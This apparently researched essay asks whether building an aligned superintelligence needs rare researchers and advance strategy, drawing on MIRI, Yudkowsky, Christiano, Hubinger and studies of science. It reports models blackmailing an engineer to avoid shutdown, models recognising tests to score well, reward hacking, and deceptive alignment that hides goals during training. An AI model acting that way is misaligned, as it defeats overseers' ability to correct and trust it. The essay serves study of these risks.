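# Does building an aligned superintelligence require specialised talent and advance strategy, and how would AI developers prepare?

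## What would a perfectly aligned superintelligence be, and why prepare for one?

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. A superintelligence is an AI that substantially exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one yet, but a small research field has spent about two decades studying how to align one. Its members disagree about what success would take. Some think exceptional people and a worked-out strategy must be in place before anyone builds such a system. Others expect ordinary engineering, a larger workforce or AI systems themselves to solve the problem, and a few doubt that any team could be ready in time.

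In the first essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines superintelligence as AI that is far better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task where such superiority is possible. Large organisations don't meet this standard. Carlsmith borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. If Microsoft or the whole of Brazil had played Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2000, it would probably have done little better than its best single player.

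Alignment is a problem because developers write a training procedure for a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The procedure adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the model's outputs score well. *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the subject by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), divides the difficulty in two. Outer alignment means picking the right goal. For example, an agent rewarded for its score in a game may find a way to collect points for ever without finishing the game. Inner alignment means getting the chosen goal into the system. MIRI illustrates this difficulty with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for junk food.

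### Perfect alignment and sufficient alignment

Perfect alignment, taken literally, would mean that a system never deviates harmfully in any situation it could encounter. Sufficient alignment allows some deviations, as long as they do not add up to a catastrophe. Hardly anyone, even among pessimists, demands perfect alignment.

Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, opens his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin" by saying he would accept a powerful AI that carried out one huge engineering task with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth of ability.) He does not ask for provable alignment, or for an AI that shares exact human values. He argues that present techniques fall short even of the lower standard he would accept.

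Carlsmith, who is more hopeful, also rejects perfection as the standard. He counts the problem as solved once people have built superintelligent agents and can safely get the main benefits from them without a "loss of control", in which AIs that seek power nobody intended them to have end up dominating the planet. He contrasts this standard with "complete alignment", where the AI fully shares the values its makers would endorse after unlimited reflection.

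An old argument for wanting complete alignment is that a superintelligence would pursue its long-term goals extremely hard and nobody could correct it or switch it off, so any small mistake in its goals would grow until the future held nothing of value. Carlsmith does not take these steps for granted. Developers may be able to limit the system's options, train in constraints on how it pursues its goals, such as a rule against lying, and keep the ability to correct it. If any of these works even moderately well, a slightly wrong goal need not be catastrophic.

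There is little agreement on how low the risk must be. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported in early 2026 that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. A risk of 5–8% easily meets Yudkowsky's standard but is far too high for the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks companies must make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks that society tolerates from nuclear reactors.

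### How small error rates add up

Giving up perfection does not make the task easy, because a capable system acts very many times. Suppose an AI takes 10,000 decisions, each with a 0.01% chance of a disastrous error, and suppose the decisions are independent. The chance of no disaster is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times:

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If any error would be a disaster, a system that is right 99.99% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 decisions. For *n* decisions, each with a small error chance *p*, the chance of no disaster is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, so the risk depends on the product *np*. A 99% chance of getting through 10,000 decisions without a disaster requires an error rate of about one in a million, and the same chance over a billion decisions requires about one in a hundred billion.

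Ordinary testing will usually miss rates like these. If a model fails on 0.01% of queries, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of showing no failures. Developers evaluate models on hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for forecasting risk at larger scales. It estimates the probability, however small, that each test query produces a bad response, then extrapolates from the riskiest queries to a much larger set. When it used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method is useful, but it assumes that the test queries resemble those in real use.

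The 37% figure assumes that errors are independent, meaning that an error in one decision doesn't change the chance of an error in the next. Errors in real systems can be far from independent. For example, training might have a 1% chance of producing a model with a hidden flaw that causes disaster in 1% of its decisions, and a 99% chance of producing a flawless one. The average error rate per decision is still 0.01%, but the chance of no disaster is now about 99%, and if disasters do occur, there will be about a hundred.

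When today's AI agents carry out tasks with many steps, an error in one step can carry over into later ones. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The original fault typically entered about 18% of the way through, and later steps built on it. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Whether the error rate stays constant during a task is still an open question. Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that it does, then concluded in 2026 that it probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same apparent fall even if the rate within each task never changed.

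Independence also matters when a developer relies on several safeguards. Three checks that each miss 1% of dangerous actions would together miss one in a million if their errors were independent, but still 1% if they all missed the same actions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, and that the overlap is larger among more accurate models and among those from the same developer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 67 models all failed together on 17 of 330 mathematics questions, about two and a half times as often as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. Mathematics questions are very different from catastrophes, but the result is a reason to be wary of multiplying small probabilities together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) recommends that researchers favour safety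 techniques that fail in different ways from the leading ones.

### Does computability theory rule alignment out?

Some authors think alignment is hopeless. A 2025 article in Scientific American called it "a fool's errand" on grounds of scale. A more exact argument comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a computer program can answer. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument and explains why it proves less than it seems to.

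No program can read the code of any AI and always correctly answer "aligned" or "misaligned". If such a verifier existed, someone could write an AI that runs a copy of it on the AI's own code. The AI would produce a forbidden output if the answer were "aligned" and only permitted outputs if it were "misaligned", so the verifier would be wrong either way. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice proved in 1953, generalises this to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

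The theorem concerns methods that must work for every program. It covers addition as much as alignment, yet engineers build calculators without trouble. The LessWrong post *design implement and verify* describes a routine that adds two numbers correctly unless some arbitrary other program eventually stops running. No general method can determine whether such a routine always adds correctly, but nobody writes calculators that way. A developer needs one program that is safe, not a method for sorting all possible programs into safe and unsafe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), answers an earlier paper in much the same way, arguing that people can design programs to be transparent and predictable.

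Proving that a particular program is safe can be a concrete task. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) defines a program as safe if no violation occurs on any input, after any number of steps. An engineer can prove this by induction, showing that the program starts in a safe state and that no step leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. Researchers have used similar methods to verify an operating-system kernel and a compiler. Some safe programs have no such proof, but a designer who can't find one can choose a different design.

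In the constructive half of their paper, Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from components with proven properties, using only operations that preserve those properties, and ensuring that the system always halts. A simple neural network with a fixed input of *L* bits always halts, so in principle one could check all 2ᴸ inputs. This is impossible in practice, because at 300 bits the inputs already outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, notes that checking such networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in the worst case. A design that needs less computation runs a "judge" program on each output and substitutes a harmless one whenever the judge rejects it. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues concede that defining the judge is the main difficulty. The guarantee also weakens when the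 model runs in a loop as an agent, because judging single outputs gives no assurance about what a long series of them will do.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers the harder case of an AI that rewrites itself. He accepts that a fixed system can have a proof of safety, but applies Rice's theorem to arbitrary self-modifications to show that no algorithm can determine in general whether the proof will still hold after the next modification. A developer could require a new proof for each version, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that any such restriction sacrifices generality, speed or exactness.

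*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes having a powerful AI find the proofs. Humans would then need to understand only the specification and a proof checker of perhaps a few hundred lines. Writing the specification is still difficult because nobody has a formal definition of harm for a system that acts freely in the world. Developers also did not design today's large models to be checkable. Both obstacles are serious, but nobody has proved that they are permanent.

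### Why preparation might have to come first

If sufficient alignment is possible, developers might work towards it in the usual way, by building something, watching it fail and fixing it. The case for preparing in advance is that this method may stop working when it matters most.

MIRI argues that some failures can occur only in a capable system. A weak model has no real opportunity to seize power, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what a stronger model would do with such an opportunity. A system with the wrong goals and enough understanding of its situation would also have reason to behave well until it could no longer be stopped. After that, its developers could not retrain it, and perhaps nobody would survive to try again. MIRI concludes that developers must make the first system with that much capability safe using methods they could test only on weaker ones. Yudkowsky calls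 this getting alignment right on the "first critical try".

He does think the problem is solvable. He writes in "AGI Ruin" that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, since the methods that work may well be simple. But we don't have the century of trial and error that would produce the textbook.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, agrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the first critical try has to succeed, but he thinks researchers can learn useful things before it. He argues that they can build and study small-scale models of alignment failures. He also argues that developers don't have to jump from a weak system to an overwhelmingly powerful one, because they can keep training AI as its intelligence gradually rises.

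Evidence since then partly supports him. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, described tests in which one AI agent tries to provoke misbehaviour in the company's models and another model rates the result. By this measure, which Leike calls very imperfect, the models of September 2025 were much better aligned than those of May, and the November model was better still. Fairly simple additions to the training data almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour. He expects progress towards more capable systems to look continuous, so that safeguards can develop along with the models.

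But Leike also wrote that this was alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced. Models have since become considerably more capable. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) likewise reports that more capable models are better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

The dispute is therefore about whether dangerous failures appear early in a milder form. The test case is deception, which Christiano thinks researchers can study in advance. Researchers now deliberately produce misaligned models, called "model organisms", in the laboratory for this purpose. Yudkowsky answers that this helps only with failures that somebody has foreseen, and only if a fix found in the laboratory still works on the real failure. Improvement from one model to the next is good evidence about failures that developers have already met,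 but weak evidence about failures that occur only when a model has a real chance of taking over. Even Christiano grants that a clearer plan further in advance would be better if the problem turns out to be severe and arrives quickly.

A plan is not the same thing as a team of exceptional people, though, and the call to prepare for superintelligence usually combines three claims:

- Rare talent is needed. Only a small number of people have the abilities that the decisive research requires, as Yudkowsky believes, and more staff or more money cannot replace them.
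- A strategy is needed. A developer must have worked out what to build, in what order, what evidence of safety to demand and when to stop, because good research will not settle these questions by itself.
- Both must exist in advance. The people and the plan have to be ready before the first system that is too capable to correct, whenever forecasters expect it, because there will be no time to assemble them afterwards.

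A reader may accept any one of these and reject the others. For example, someone who thinks ordinary engineers are enough may still want thousands of them trained years ahead. Another reader may believe that a few brilliant researchers will decide the outcome, but expect them to work out a strategy during the project.

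## Does alignment need a rare kind of researcher?

The claim that alignment needs exceptional people goes back to an early recruiting plan. In 2012 MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, hoped to host a team that would build a "Friendly AI", its term for an aligned superintelligence. In *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, described the people he wanted. He wasn't certain that such a team was the best route to a good outcome, but he thought such people would be useful whatever the route.

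### The six criteria of 2012

Muehlhauser wanted each member of the team to have all of the following:

- Mathematical ability at roughly the level of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, because the team would have to create a lot of new mathematics.
- Trustworthiness, because most of the work would concern the design of powerful AI and could be dangerous in careless hands.
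- Altruism, since the fate of humanity might rest with the team.
- Determination, because the problem is very hard.
- Deep commitment to reducing AI risk, so that a hedge fund or Google could not hire members away along with what they knew.
- Unusual rationality, to avoid philosophical confusion and to help the group work together.

Muehlhauser called such people "superhero mathematicians" and wrote that the number alive "may be very close to 0". The institute would therefore have to create them. He thought mathematical ability was harder to change than the other traits, so his plan began with finding people who already had it. The institute would then teach them about AI risk and rationality, and concentrate on the few who became deeply committed. From those it would pick the most altruistic, trustworthy and determined, and try them out for three months before choosing the best.

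Six criteria can leave few or no candidates, even from a large pool. To illustrate with invented pass rates, suppose ten million people have a degree in a quantitative subject, and a fixed share of those remaining meets each successive criterion.

| Criterion | Share who pass (invented) | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-level mathematics | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Trustworthy | 1 in 2 | 5,000 |
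| Altruistic | 1 in 5 | 1,000 |
| Determined | 1 in 4 | 250 |
| Unusually rational | 1 in 10 | 25 |
| Deeply committed to reducing AI risk | 1 in 1,000 | 0.025 |

A result of 0.025 people means about a one in forty chance that one such person exists. Most of the criteria in the example are strict, but five of them still leave 25 candidates. Commitment to AI risk rules out the rest, and it is the criterion that a good argument is most likely to change. If the institute could persuade one in five of the 25, it would have a team of five. Muehlhauser also named commitment as the main reason for his estimate, and his plan makes sense as an attempt to raise the share of candidates who meet that criterion.

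The example also assumes that the traits are independent and that every member needs all six. If rational and altruistic people are more likely than others to care about AI risk, the true number is higher. A team could also divide some traits among its members. For example, everyone might need to be trustworthy, but only a few might need to be brilliant at mathematics.

Readers of the post objected mostly to the olympiad standard. One, a medallist in a different science olympiad, recalled the questions as fairly easy and said that two former teammates were now studying medicine "to make money". A filter based on contests misses people who never entered one, and good teachers or keen parents may account for much of a medallist's success. Contestants also train for years on artificial problems, which may be poor practice for research. Someone proposed judging candidates by their original research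 instead, but another commenter replied that young people seldom have any, and that the adviser who chose and guided a student's project may deserve much of the credit. The best defence of contests was that they produce fewer false positives than almost any other sign available before a research career begins.

Some commenters doubted that mathematical ability was the scarce skill. One wanted people with "a strong suspicion that flaws lurk in every idea", and asked who would catch the mistakes of a team's only philosopher. A young mathematician wrote that a new theory usually takes a few people with creative ideas and many who can understand and develop them, so it might be cheaper to hire more ordinary mathematicians who met the other criteria. Another pointed to the Wright brothers, who got further with a wind tunnel than they would have with advanced mathematics.

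### The 2013 conversation

In October 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed MIRI's strategy with three friendly critics. Holden Karnofsky was co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is an edited transcript of the discussion, and MIRI (2014) summarised the disagreements.

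Muehlhauser said he wanted "literally the smartest people in the world" to work on the technical problems and think about strategy. Steinhardt thought this was too simple because people have different relevant skills, and he wasn't sure that mathematicians had the best set for this problem.

Karnofsky asked Yudkowsky what he could do that no academic could. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't really know, and that if he could describe the skill precisely he would already have written exercises for it. He did say that part of it is trying to break your own ideas. People in computer security do this with the algorithms they invent, he said, but people who propose designs for a Friendly AI almost never ask how their own design would fail. He added that when he started out he had gone through about ten rounds of inventing a theory and refuting it and still ended up with a bad one, and that other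 people had not done even those ten rounds.

The critics had a more ordinary explanation. Karnofsky thought academics mainly lack "cause neutrality", a willingness to choose problems by how much they matter. He also thought few people criticised their own ideas about Friendly AI because few took the subject seriously, and that the criticism would come once good researchers took it seriously. He added that a field can be good at criticism even when its individual members are not.

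Amodei thought the argument was circular because Yudkowsky's only evidence for an unusual skill was how people thought about Friendly AI, and Yudkowsky himself was the judge of who thought well about it. When Amodei asked for an example from any other field, Yudkowsky again mentioned computer security, whose practitioners he called "super-trained" for this kind of criticism. He also objected that he was not claiming an innate gift, only reporting that hardly anyone else was doing the work. But the security example helps his critics, since it suggests that a profession can train its members to attack their own designs. The habit may be rare in alignment only because nobody has taught it there.

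Steinhardt worried that Yudkowsky judged people by how much they agreed with what he found obvious. He suggested that nobody should judge newcomers by their specific proposals for at least the first hundred hours, and that general research skills would be a better guide. Yudkowsky preferred to see the skill before believing that someone had it. He acknowledged that the researcher Benja Fallenstein, who had spent many weeks on the problem, might be acquiring it.

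Karnofsky thought the problem was harder than MIRI's plan implied, too hard for any team that Yudkowsky trained personally. He said it needed a large, decentralised academic field like string theory. Yudkowsky said he would find this more attractive if he could picture a world where everyone knew how to build a safe AI and nobody had built an unsafe one five years earlier. He thought most of the knowledge needed to build a safe AI was knowledge of how to build any AI. Secrecy would keep the team small, so its members would need to be exceptional.

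The group also disagreed about whether safety has to shape an AI's design from the start. If it does, the system's designers need the rare skill, and specialists who arrive later cannot make up for its absence. Yudkowsky was willing to include a well-understood component, such as a vision system that had learned from data, in a design meant to be safe, but he doubted that anyone could take a system assembled from whatever worked and make it safe afterwards. An AI may behave well ten thousand times and then differently once it is much more capable or has modified itself. Muehlhauser compared the task to writing autopilot software, for which engineers choose a different architecture than they would if only performance mattered.

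Steinhardt said that the more technical work researchers do on safety, the later in development someone can add it. He thought building safety in from the start takes the least technical work but the most persuasion, because the people building the AI have to agree to it.

Later events don't settle whose judgement was better. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that learns to make people smile and eventually fills the universe with smiling faces, and Steinhardt and Amodei found that whole class of failure implausible. Models that earn reward in ways their developers didn't intend are now a familiar problem, so Yudkowsky foresaw the general mechanism better, although nobody has seen the catastrophic version. In the same conversation he said that neural networks had "lost". When Steinhardt told him they were the hottest thing in the field, Yudkowsky distinguished the newer kinds from the older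 ones he had in mind. Today's leading models are neural networks, so someone with a talent for seeing how a design might fail can evidently still misjudge which designs people will build.

### The argument from rare insight

Yudkowsky set out a more developed, four-step argument in the last part of his pessimistic 2022 essay.

1. Somebody has to foresee the deepest flaws, because they may appear only on the first critical try.
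2. Foreseeing a flaw is a different skill from understanding one. Yudkowsky wrote that reading his list of dangers could not turn anyone into a core alignment researcher. Such a person would have been able to write the list unprompted.
3. Very few people can do this. As evidence he pointed out that after two decades he was still the one writing the list. He doubted that celebrated geniuses from other fields could replace him, since they had proved themselves on problems where it soon becomes clear who is right.
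4. People who lack the skill cannot recognise it. They cannot tell good alignment work from bad, and neither can the people who fund it.

It follows that a larger workforce or budget won't help much. Yudkowsky thought a billion dollars would buy mostly noise and drown out what little progress others were making. He conceded that talented people in their twenties who were truly interested and had done the reading were more likely to contribute than someone picked at random.

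Yudkowsky had made the skill a formal requirement some years earlier. His *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in 2017 and published in 2022, lists "alignment mindset" alongside five conditions that concern a project's organisation and resources. The term is close to what computer experts call a security mindset, the habit of assuming that a system has unseen flaws and designing it so that safety doesn't depend on finding them all. In the discussion below the document, Rob Bensinger of MIRI quoted a 2017 strategy summary that describes this more practically. According to the summary, developers should be able to state every basic assumption behind their belief that a system is safe, check each one, and change the system only in ways that keep it understandable. An outsider could at least ask to see the list of assumptions.

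If there is only one critical try, as Christiano also believes, then alignment does require foresight. The gap between following an argument and originating it is familiar from mathematics, where many people can check a proof they could never have found.

The evidence that almost nobody has the skill is weaker. People who shared Yudkowsky's views had little reason to duplicate his list, and people who disagreed would have written something else. He also acknowledged that others might have had the knowledge without being able to write it up. In 2022 Bensinger called people who could generate promising new alignment ideas MIRI's top priority and "empirically rare", and employers in the field still say they are short of people who can start new research directions. But MIRI was deciding which ideas counted as promising, so Amodei's complaint about circularity applies here too.

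MIRI's record is the closest thing to a test. For years it recruited for mathematical ability and concern about AI risk, roughly as Muehlhauser had proposed. Bensinger reported in the same discussion that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares felt their past alignment research had failed, or at least moved too slowly to matter. Someone who believes in rare talent can conclude that the standard was still too low, while a critic can answer that MIRI put gifted people on theory when they needed experiments. We can't tell which of them is right from a single organisation's work on a problem that nobody else had solved either.

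### Who could recognise the skill?

Taken literally, the fourth step would make the argument useless to a developer. A manager who lacks the skill would have to choose among candidates who all claim to have it, with no way to tell who does. Asking Yudkowsky would not help for long. He wrote that funders could not judge the work unless he looked over their shoulders, and that he did not have the stamina to do so. The manager would also need some reason to trust his judgment.

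Alignment may depend less on rare researchers, though, if other people can check the flaws they find. Someone who would never have thought of a failure can often see it when another person describes it, and more easily when that person demonstrates it. A story about smiling faces did not convince Steinhardt and Amodei, but a working example of a model cheating on its reward would have been harder to dismiss.

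An employer could therefore test how well candidates find flaws, and researchers have already built models suited to such a test. In one experiment at Anthropic, they deliberately gave a model a hidden objective, which was to produce whatever answers its scoring program would rate highly. A developer could hand models like this to job candidates and see who discovers what is wrong. The test would be imperfect, because it would measure how well people find planted flaws rather than ones nobody has imagined. It would still be better than judging candidates by their reputation or by whether they agree with the interviewer.

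Yudkowsky suggested paying people for good work after they had done it. He had more hope in a credible promise of large rewards for anyone who produced such work than in grants to people expected to do well. Nobody would have to identify talent in advance, but somebody would still have to recognise good work early enough for it to be useful.

Bensinger wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches, and much of the field then to move to whichever did best, because MIRI did not know in advance which would work. Adding researchers would not have been enough for him, since he also complained that nearly everyone working on alignment full-time made assumptions so optimistic that their research could not help if MIRI was right. His proposal makes sense only if researchers can eventually tell which approach has worked. It fits a milder version of the fourth step, in which outsiders judge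 the skill badly and late but can improve with practice and better tests.

Even if only the milder version is true, a developer that starts looking for such people just before it trains a dangerous system will probably choose badly. Starting years earlier would give it time to see what candidates discover and to learn from its mistakes in judging them.

### The case for capable engineers

Plenty of people in the field think the search for rare minds has been a distraction. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that many alignment researchers were doing abstract theory with little connection to real machine-learning models, while hardly anyone worked directly on aligning systems more capable than people. On this view, the field lacked good machine-learning researchers working on the right problem.

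Yudkowsky doubts that geniuses from other fields can do alignment, because it lacks the quick, clear feedback those fields provide. Experiments can supply some of that feedback. Transformer describes how researchers use model organisms, which are models they deliberately make misaligned, to test whether a given kind of misalignment can occur, how easily it arises, and how well a proposed remedy works in a setting where success is measurable. Someone who trains a model to misbehave and then tries to fix it finds out within weeks whether the fix worked. Good engineers can learn a subject this way without a gift for foresight, because they can see their mistakes.

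Even MIRI saw a role for people who could neither generate new ideas nor run a large project by themselves. In 2022 Bensinger advised such applicants to try Redwood Research, an alignment group that he said was much more eager to hire engineers than MIRI was. This division of labour resembles the one the young mathematician had described ten years before.

Yudkowsky's objection that model organisms help only with failures somebody has foreseen still applies, so how much the field needs unusual foresight depends on how hard alignment is. Competent people will identify the possible failures if there are few and most are obvious. But if hardly anyone would think of the worst failures, the engineers may work well for years and still miss them.

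### Olah's scale of difficulty

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a graph that many researchers use to discuss how hard alignment is. Its scale runs from trivial to impossible, with points in between for problems about as hard as building a steam engine, the Apollo programme and solving P versus NP. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, and it has been open for more than fifty years. Researchers can spread their estimates across the scale instead of choosing a single point.

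Olah's comparison is about difficulty, not hiring, but each level suggests a different workforce. Engineers improved the steam engine by building it and learning from what went wrong, including boiler explosions that killed people. Apollo needed several hundred thousand workers, most of whom were not geniuses, and a plan for how their parts would fit together. The argument from rare insight would be strongest at the P versus NP level, where one person with the right idea could be worth more than any number of competent people without it. But some hard problems, like Apollo, instead call for many ordinary people and good organisation.

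Researchers disagree about how hard alignment is, and they have no agreed way to measure the difficulty of an unsolved problem. According to *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Yudkowsky, Soares and John Wentworth hold the harshest view, expecting a sudden jump in capability and only one chance to get things right, while Christiano and the staff of the major AI companies do not share it. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) surveys progress so far and estimates the difficulty on Olah's scale, but its author also asked other researchers for their own answers and objections.

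Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were pretty well aligned. If developers only had to train away bad behaviour that they could easily detect, he expected alignment to be about as hard as building the steam engine, and he expected them to succeed. But he thought it was still very possible that alignment would be as hard as the Apollo programme, because the reasons to expect a hard problem did not yet apply. He was more doubtful that it would be as hard as resolving P versus NP, though he thought it might come close.

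Hubinger's argument begins with oversight. When a person can read a record of what a model did and see whether it was wrong, developers have a reliable standard for correcting the model. They lose that standard once a model's work is too complex for people to follow. In November 2025 he thought this had not really happened. People wanted an AI's help in reading some records because they were long, not because they were too hard to understand.

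He also asked whether models behave well for the right reasons, so that they will keep doing so where nobody can check. At the start of 2024 he had listed three ways this could go wrong and given a rough probability that each would become a catastrophic problem.

One was that a model might become misaligned simply from learning to predict huge amounts of text, the first stage of its training. He had put the probability at 5–10%, but lowered it to 1–5% by late 2025 because much larger models still showed no sign of this misalignment.

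Another, at 10–15%, was that later training might bring out a misaligned "persona", a character that the model has learned to imitate. Developers had already met an easy form of this problem, in which the model revealed the bad persona, often by writing out the persona's intentions in its visible reasoning. Hubinger expected such personas to become harder to detect as models improved. A weak model imitates a superintelligence poorly, so training favours simpler characters, some of which resemble the villainous AIs of fiction. A stronger model can imitate its best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave, and if that character is misaligned, it may be much better at concealing its misalignment.

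Hubinger's greatest worry, at 20–25%, was training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Such training rewards a model for acquiring resources and influence, and may turn it into an agent with long-term goals of its own. If the model then behaved well during training to keep those goals, training would no longer correct them. Hubinger wrote that developers had done little training of this kind so far but were clearly moving towards it.

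These probabilities are Hubinger's own judgement, and he does not derive them from data. He expects developers to need what he calls "one-shotting" alignment, which means choosing a training method that they trust to work even though they can't reliably check the result. This requires the foresight that Yudkowsky demands, but Hubinger, who works inside a leading company, proposes to achieve it mostly by building model organisms of the failures he fears and testing training methods on them beforehand. A few people would have to imagine the right failures, and a larger number of capable engineers could build the model organisms and run the tests.

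### What experiments in 2026 add

Alignment would look more like the steam engine if training a model to behave well in one setting reliably made it behave well in others. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes took badly misaligned actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, tested whether good behaviour carries over between settings by comparing ways of training such actions out of older versions of the company's model, Claude.

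The obvious method, training the model on dilemmas like those in the test, improved its test score, but separate audits found no matching improvement. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas worked better. The model's own misbehaviour on the fictional test fell to about zero, although the training looked quite different from the test. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

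*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of recent papers, points out that the obvious method can do harm by suppressing the behaviour that a test measures while leaving the rest of the misalignment in place. Developers then can't rely on the test to detect what remains. A team with no separate audits could easily have mistaken the improved score for success.

A score near zero can also be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% misaligned on Anthropic's tests, but had also become much better at recognising when it was in a test. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weak evidence of what it would do when it believes the situation is real.

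The results of Kutasov and colleagues also concern the easier of Hubinger's cases. Anthropic traced the blackmail mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on its own survival, Ars Technica reported in *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Hubinger expected this kind of fictional villain to be easy to spot. Removing the behaviour is a real achievement, but it provides little evidence about a model that hides its aims well or one that has acquired goals through long tasks in the world.

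The study suggests that alignment is harder than the easiest part of Olah's scale, because the obvious kind of training didn't generalise. But the researchers found a better method through ordinary experiments, so the study doesn't show that alignment is as hard as P versus NP.

They found it as a team, by comparing several kinds of training and auditing the outcome separately. The separate audits applied a security mindset, and because they were part of the experiment's design, other engineers can copy them. This favours Karnofsky's view that a field can supply the criticism its members lack. Leike, who worked on the study, goes further and expects AI systems to take over much of this kind of research.

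Experiments have so far been less useful for predicting which training will carry over to situations unlike any test. Hubinger lists better predictions of this kind among the field's greatest needs. Until researchers can make them, a developer will depend on staff who can think of situations its tests have missed. Computer security shows that people can learn this skill to some degree, but there is little evidence about how many could learn it well enough to work on a superintelligence.

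## What do other sciences show about top researchers, larger workforces and deliberate field-building?

Alignment is too young to have much of a record of who solves its hard problems, but economists have used the records of older sciences to measure how much depends on the best people. They study what happened after scientists died or left for reasons unrelated to their colleagues' work. Simply comparing groups with and without a famous scientist would be misleading, because good researchers seek each other out.

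### When a leading scientist disappears

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) followed the collaborators of 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active. It compared nearly all of the 5,267 medical school faculty who had written papers with one of these scientists to similar researchers whose own eminent co-author was still alive. After the death, the collaborators' yearly output, weighted by the citation record of the journals they published in, fell by 5–8% and showed no sign of recovering.

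Interrupted projects cannot explain most of the fall, since the average collaborator had last published with the star nine years before the death. The fall was largest for collaborators whose topics were most similar to the star's. Neither working at the same institution as the star nor the size of the star's grants made a clear difference. Azoulay and colleagues infer that the collaborators had lost a source of ideas, though they call the evidence circumstantial.

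The average star had 47 such collaborators. If each lost 5–8% of a typical output, the star had been adding about as much work as two to four of them would have produced, on top of his or her own papers. That is a lot for one person, but Yudkowsky's argument from rare insight requires a much larger effect, in which the work fails without the right person, however many others are doing it.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 star scientists who died while still active. It compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had worked with about 31,000 similar subfields whose stars had survived. After a star's death, papers by the star's collaborators in these subfields fell by about 21%. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, and five years after the death this increase fully offset the decline. Most of the extra papers came from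 scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before, and an unusually large share of those papers became highly cited.

The stars do not seem to have kept outsiders away on purpose. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review federal health grants, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous figure, and they found that more outsiders arrived where the star had been more eminent. The newcomers did not increase their total output, because they did less in the subfields they had come from.

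This is a warning for any field that relies on a few recognised leaders, especially if those leaders judge newcomers by whether they share the leaders' views, as Steinhardt feared Yudkowsky did. But American medical schools employ more than 200,000 faculty, so plenty of trained people were close enough to move into a vacant subfield. Alignment would have to draw its newcomers from machine learning, where most people work on something else and earn well doing it. Azoulay and colleagues also caution against applying their results to sciences where people collaborate differently.

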